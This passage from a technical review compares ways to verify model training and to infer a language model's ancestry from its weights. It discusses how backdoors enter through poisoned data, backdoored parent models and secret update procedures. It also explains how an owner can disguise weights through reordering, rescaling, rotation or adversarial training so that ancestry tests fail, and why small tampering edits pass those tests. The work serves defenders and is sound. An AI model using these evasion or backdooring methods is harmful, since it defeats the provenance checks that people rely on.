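| zkLLMPoT | The final checkpoint has the stated score | 131 seconds for the main operations on one text | 13 billion parameters | Cryptographic assumptions and the auditor's choice of test |
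| Secure hardware | An approved program ran with the stated settings | Low compared with cryptographic proofs | No comparable test | The chip manufacturer and the enclave software |

The most important difference between methods for detecting a single altered checkpoint is whether they check every update or only a sample. Only zero-knowledge proofs and secure hardware can cover every update without someone repeating the whole run. Zero-knowledge proofs are too slow for large models, and secure hardware replaces trust in the trainer with trust in the hardware's manufacturer. Witnesses and OVIG are practical for more ordinary use, but they are best suited to catching a trainer who cheats often.

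A company that trains its own models has an easier task because it doesn't have to convince an outsider. After an incident, it can return to its signed checkpoints and replay every training interval in which an intruder had access. It would still need to allow for rounding differences, unless it could reproduce the original hardware and software exactly.

### Poisoned data, tampered parents and secret procedures

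A fine-tuned model could contain a backdoor even if a zero-knowledge proof covered every update of the training run with no margin of error. The equation for an honest step depends on a parent model, a dataset and an update procedure, and an attacker can corrupt any of these before training starts.

If someone adds 90 poisoned examples to a dataset of 200,000 and the trainer then commits to the dataset, the proof will correctly show that every example, including the poisoned ones, belonged to it. The commitment does make later investigation easier. Witnesses stores a short hash for every run of tokens above a certain length, so anyone who discovers a poisoned text can check a model's certificate to see whether the model trained on it.

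Proving that every training update was correct does not rule out a backdoor inherited from the parent model. If a company downloads a backdoored base model, records its digest as θ₀ and fine-tunes it honestly, a backdoor such as P-Trojan may still work nearly every time afterwards. Liu and Sharma explicitly make no claim about the starting model. They assume that a verifier who has a copy would notice anything wrong with it, which is optimistic given how many backdoors have escaped inspection. A model trained from scratch starts from random numbers instead of a parent, but an attacker may be able to corrupt these too, as in Goldwasser and colleagues' random-feature constructions.

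A verifier worried about backdoors should also insist on reading the update procedure. Witnesses lets a trainer keep the procedure secret from the verifier and proves only that it stayed the same throughout training. A secret procedure could multiply the gradients of marked examples, as Rahaman and colleagues' extension does, and the code for this would fit within the size limit.

To rule out a tampered parent, the company would need a similar proof for the training of the base model and any models it came from, back to the random starting weights. Publishers would have to produce these records during training, because nobody can create a trustworthy log after a run ends. For models without such records, a company can only look for signs of ancestry in the weights and outputs.

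## Inferring a model's ancestry from its weights

A fine-tuned model usually contains evidence of its parent even if nobody kept records of its training, because fine-tuning tends to move the parent's weights only a little. The simplest way to measure how much remains is the cosine similarity between the two lists of weights:

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖)

If a parent has the weights (3, 4) and fine-tuning changes them to (3.1, 3.9), the cosine between the two sets of weights is 0.9996. Models trained separately start from different random weights and end up with different ones, even when they are trained on the same data. Two random lists of *n* numbers typically have a cosine of about 1/√*n*, or 0.0002 for a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns. Bin Adil and Aamir found a cosine of 0.998 between Mistral-7B and its 4-bit copy, but only 0.003 between that copy and an unrelated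 model of the same shape.

### From a similarity score to a test

A high similarity score means little without scores from unrelated models for comparison. In the dispute over Huawei's Pangu Pro, anonymous accusers reported a correlation of 0.927 between that model and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. People argued about the number for days before somebody showed that unrelated pairs scored roughly 0.3 to 0.7 on the same measure.

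To calibrate a test, an investigator compares the reference model with *n* models known to be unrelated. The suspect's p-value is then

*p* = (number of unrelated models that score at least as high + 1) / (*n* + 1)

If the suspect scores higher than each of 19 unrelated models, *p* is 1/20, or 5 per cent. Getting *p* down to 1 per cent takes 99 unrelated models. These models also have to be independent of one another, so 19 fine-tunes of the same base count as little more than one.

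The method in *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) does not need such a collection. To compare two models, it generates alternative copies of the first that would have been as likely as the original if the two models had started from independent random weights. It then checks how often a copy resembles the second model as closely as the original does. This gives exact p-values under certain assumptions about the architecture and training, even if both models were trained on the same data. Among the 210 pairs of 21 open-weight models, the tests identified every related pair.

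### Training Leaves Traces

Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, first remove a pattern that trained models share whatever their ancestry. In the feed-forward part of a layer, one matrix reads the model's internal state into hidden units and another writes the result back. Multiplying the two gives a square matrix *M*. In trained models, the diagonal of *M* tends to stand out, probably because each layer learns a correction to the state instead of replacing it. The method subtracts the average of the diagonal:

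*E* = *M* − (tr(*M*)/*d*) *I*

where tr(*M*) is the sum of the diagonal, *d* the number of rows and *I* the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If *M* has the rows (−3, 1) and (0, −1), the average of its diagonal is −2, and *E* has the rows (−1, 1) and (0, 1). The ancestry score is the cosine between the two models' versions of *E*, averaged over matching layers.

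On 45 pairs of language models with about 30 million parameters, the score separated descendants from other models perfectly. The lowest-scoring descendant, which had lost 70 per cent of its weights to pruning, scored 0.855, and no other model scored above 0.004. But an ordinary cosine between the weights also separated these pairs perfectly, so the benchmark was too easy to show that removing the shared pattern helps. The two methods perform differently only when someone disguises the weights.

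Thakur and Khoury also compared LLaMA-2-7B with ten public models. Two lightly modified descendants, Llama 2 Chat and Vicuna, scored 0.995 and 0.996. CodeLlama, which had much more further training, scored 0.336. The seven unrelated models had the same architecture, and none scored above 0.0004. (The paper's text gives a limit of 0.00005, which its own table contradicts for one model.)

The gap between 0.336 and 0.0004 is convincing for models like these, but with seven unrelated models *p* can't fall below 1/8. Seven independent comparisons without a false alarm are also compatible, at the 95 per cent confidence level, with a true false-alarm rate as high as 35 per cent. The case study provides even less evidence about missed descendants, since only CodeLlama had moved far from its parent. It is not known how much further training would hide the relationship completely.

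### modelDNA and merged models

Bin Adil and Aamir's tool, modelDNA, checks a 7-billion-parameter model in about two minutes by reading 100 to 300 MB of the 15 GB download. It selects weights according to their layer and function, so it reads the same positions in any two models of the same shape. It compares these samples and summary statistics of the matrices with records of 37 base models.

The developers consider a false accusation worse than a missed relationship. The tool therefore reports a match only when it estimates the probability at 90 per cent or more, and calls anything between 50 and 90 per cent unresolved. If it can't compute one of its measures, it uses that measure's average for unrelated pairs. In a test on public models, it named the correct parent for all 13 scored descendants and raised no false alarms on 107 unrelated pairs. Even if those pairs were independent, the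 true false-alarm rate could be as high as 2.8 per cent.

This caution suits disputes over copying. For a company looking for descendants of a backdoored model, a missed descendant is worse than a false match, because the missed model stays in use, while a false match only requires an extra inspection. The company should therefore examine unresolved cases as well as matches.

modelDNA can also estimate the recipe of a merged model, which combines the weights of several parents. Suppose a base model has the weights (10, 10), parent A has (12, 10) and parent B has (10, 11). A merge with the weights (11.2, 10.4) differs from the base by (1.2, 0.4). Parent A differs by (2, 0) and parent B by (0, 1), so the merge contains 0.6 of A's change and 0.4 of B's. Subtracting the base matters because fine-tunes of the same base are otherwise almost identical, and small errors would swamp the calculation.

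Monarch-7B's author published merge proportions of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, and the tool recovered 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. It still did not certify the model as a merge, because the mixture explained the weights only slightly better than the best single parent. The result also depends on the list of candidates. When the list for another model omitted its true parent, the fit assigned a share of 0.44 to a grandparent. If one ingredient of a merge had a backdoor, its proportion would not show whether the backdoor still worked in the merged model.

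### Reflection-70B

The dispute over Reflection-70B was one of the incidents that led Bin Adil and Aamir to build the tool. The publisher had described the model as a fine-tune of Llama 3.1. A user objected on Hugging Face that the released weights performed far below the claimed results, which included 99.2 per cent on a mathematics test, and that the model behaved like Llama 3 instead of 3.1. The publisher then uploaded a "new, working version", whose model card on Hugging Face, *Reflection Llama-3.1 70B*, lists Llama 3.1 70B Instruct as the parent.

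In the Hugging Face discussion thread *Weight diff visualization*, a user compared the first ten layers of a Reflection upload with both Llama versions. The differences looked like those of an adapter trained on Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, as the model card stated. The check left out the model's other 70 layers and lacked the calibration against unrelated models that modelDNA would supply. It supported the declared parent but had no bearing on the disputed mathematics score. It also applied to only one of several uploads with nearly the same name, so the result of an ancestry test should include the file's digest.

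### Testing whether changes in behaviour add up

Shang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*, combine weights and behaviour. From the suspected parent θₚ, the suspected child θ_c and the parent's own starting weights θ₀, they build a third model:

θ_Δ = θ₀ + θₚ − θ_c

A third model is meant to represent what fine-tuning changed. The researchers run the parent, the child and this third model on the same inputs and turn the responses into vectors. A small trained network combines the child's vector with the third model's, and the score is the similarity between the result and the parent's vector. The score should be high if the child really descends from the parent, because the knowledge kept and the knowledge lost in fine-tuning should together make up the parent's knowledge.

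The weight formula holds for any two models, related or not, because it can be rearranged to fit them. Evidence of ancestry therefore has to come from the models' behaviour and from the known families used to train the comparison. Shang and colleagues present a theorem stating that only true descendants pass the test, but the proof assumes that the difference between unrelated models can't act like a training update, which is most of what it needs to show.

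The experimental results are stronger. In one family of image classifiers, scores clustered around 0.83 to 0.88 for parents, 0.54 to 0.57 for grandparents and 0.39 to 0.45 for great-grandparents, while unrelated models mostly scored below 0.20. On public language models, the method detected 97 per cent of relationships in a Llama 3.1 family with 2 per cent false alarms, and 99 per cent in a Qwen2.5 family with 1 per cent. The starting weights of the Llama models were not available, so the researchers used the public base model as θ₀ and its fine-tunes as the parents.

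### Weight-based and output-based tests compared

Output-based tests can work when the weights are secret. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) identifies a model behind an online service by repeatedly asking for one-word answers, such as a random number from 1 to 100, and recording how often each answer appears. But models can answer alike for reasons other than descent. *TokenPrint* (2026) compares the words to which models assign high probability on 250 factual prompts. Independently trained models that had learned from identical data had an average similarity of 0.48, while fine-tunes of a shared base scored 0.39. Correcting for vocabulary lowered these scores to 0.35 and 0.33.

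Chang, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Models don't have passports*, tested NVIDIA's Nemotron models with Cisco's method, which compares weights, and one from the company VAIL, which compares outputs. NVIDIA built some of these models on Alibaba's Qwen, some on Meta's Llama and some on its own base models. For each Nemotron model, the researchers found the most similar models in a catalogue and counted how many were Qwen models.

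| Nemotron models built on | Qwen share of the 15 nearest models, by weights | Qwen share of the 100 nearest models, by outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 20.9% | 28.1% |
| NVIDIA's own base models | 11.9% | 20.4% |
| Llama | 0.0% | 3.9% |
| Qwen's share of the whole catalogue | 12.0% | 14.9% |

Both tests put the three groups in the expected order, but their results differ for the models built on NVIDIA's own bases. These models resemble Qwen more than average in their outputs but not in their weights. NVIDIA's use of Qwen models to generate training data could explain the difference, as could the tests' different catalogues and methods.

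These group averages are a poor guide to any single model. When models were compared by their weights, the Qwen share ranged from 7 to 33 per cent in both the Qwen-based models and those built on NVIDIA's own bases. When they were compared by their outputs, at least one Qwen-based model had no Qwen models among its 100 nearest. Chang and colleagues therefore treat a match as a reason for further inquiry, but not as sufficient proof of descent.

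### Distillation, new architectures and the direction of descent

In distillation, a new model (the student) learns to imitate the outputs of another (the teacher). If the student starts from random weights, it inherits the teacher's behaviour but not its weights. Thakur and Khoury's distilled models scored about 0.002 against their teachers, no higher than unrelated models. This is a failure only if distillation counts as descent. Thakur and Khoury treat such models as unrelated, while Cisco's definition of descent includes formal distillation. The broader definition is safer for tracing backdoors, because Chang and colleagues cite work in which specially designed backdoors passed from teacher to student.

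Shang and colleagues tried to detect distilled image classifiers by distilling each one back into the original architecture before testing it. They identified 76 per cent of the most accurate copies, which had 65 per cent accuracy compared with 90 per cent for the original. For copies with 49 per cent accuracy, the detection rate fell to 36 per cent. They call the 76 per cent result almost perfect, although they missed about one in four of those copies.

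Tests that compare matching layers also fail if the architecture changes. *FNF* (2026) gives the example of SOLAR-10.7B, whose developers reused the weights of Mistral-7B but increased the number of layers from 32 to 48. modelDNA returned "no match" for this true descendant. It also reported the different layer counts, but a user who read only the verdict would wrongly conclude that the models were unrelated.

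Cosine similarity is the same in either order, so it can't show which of two models is the parent, or whether they are siblings instead. Shang and colleagues' scores fall with each generation, which helped them reject grandparents falsely presented as parents, but for language models they used siblings as a stand-in for grandparents. Release dates and training records are often better evidence of which model is the parent, although a company may publish a parent after its descendant.

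### Disguised weights

An owner who wants to hide a model's ancestry can rearrange its weights without changing its answers. The owner can reorder the hidden units together with their connections, or rescale the weights. For example, if a ReLU unit has an input weight of 2 and an output weight of 3, changing these to 4 and 1.5 keeps their product at 6, so the network computes the same function. *SELF* (2025) describes a similar disguise for attention weights, in which two transformations cancel each other out.

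Reordering and rescaling do not change Thakur and Khoury's score because it uses the product of the two matrices, which stays the same under both operations. The table gives the AUC on small networks for their score and two simpler measures. Singular values describe how strongly a matrix stretches its inputs in different directions.

| Measure | Units reordered | Units strongly rescaled | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
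| Thakur and Khoury's score | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Cosine of the weights | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Singular values | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

An AUC of zero means that every disguised descendant looked less similar to its parent than every unrelated model did. On four public language models, reordering the units lowered the ordinary cosine similarity by more than 0.93 but left Thakur and Khoury's score almost unchanged.

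Their score would fail if someone rotated the model's whole internal state. They argue that rotation would change the answers of models such as LLaMA, which multiply each number in the state by a learned scale factor. But an owner could first multiply those factors into the next weight matrices and set the factors to 1, which leaves the answers unchanged. The owner could then rotate the state. The paper doesn't test this, but it follows from the arithmetic. An investigator might still notice that every scale factor was 1.

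Someone who accepts slightly worse performance can also train the weights to lower the score. In small networks, this brought the score down to that of an unrelated model while raising the network's error by only 1.5 per cent. Getting the score reliably below that level raised the error by 12 per cent. Nobody has published the equivalent increase in error for a large language model. *Independence Tests for Language Models* offers a second test, which matches the activity of hidden units. This test still works when the weights have been disguised or the architecture changed, but unlike the first, it does not give exact p-values.

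### Why a tampered checkpoint passes an ancestry test

A tampered checkpoint is still a descendant of the model it came from. The seven-neuron Lazarus edit changed about 84,000 of 8 billion weights. Even if each change were ten times the size of a typical weight, the cosine similarity with the original would be about 0.9995. Ordinary fine-tuning can produce a similar value: one public fine-tune of Llama 2 had a cosine similarity of 0.9998 with its parent, and modelDNA misclassified it as a quantized copy. A threshold that rejected the Lazarus edit would therefore also reject many untampered models.

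Sampling makes small edits even harder to detect, because modelDNA reads at most about 2 per cent of the weights. Reading all of them wouldn't solve the problem, because ancestry tests look for what two models have in common, and the evidence of tampering is in the small part that differs. Removing refusals also leaves most of the common structure in place. A positive result therefore supports a claim about where the weights came from, but it isn't evidence that nobody has tampered with them since.

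A positive result can still help a company investigating tampering. Cisco points out that if a base model turns out to have a backdoor, an ancestry test may find descendants that a list sorted by publisher would miss. If the weights match a parent other than the one the publisher declared, the company has reason to question the rest of the publisher's account. When the publisher names no parent, as with most models on Hugging Face, an ancestry test can identify the base model whose weights a defender should subtract before looking for a backdoor in the difference.
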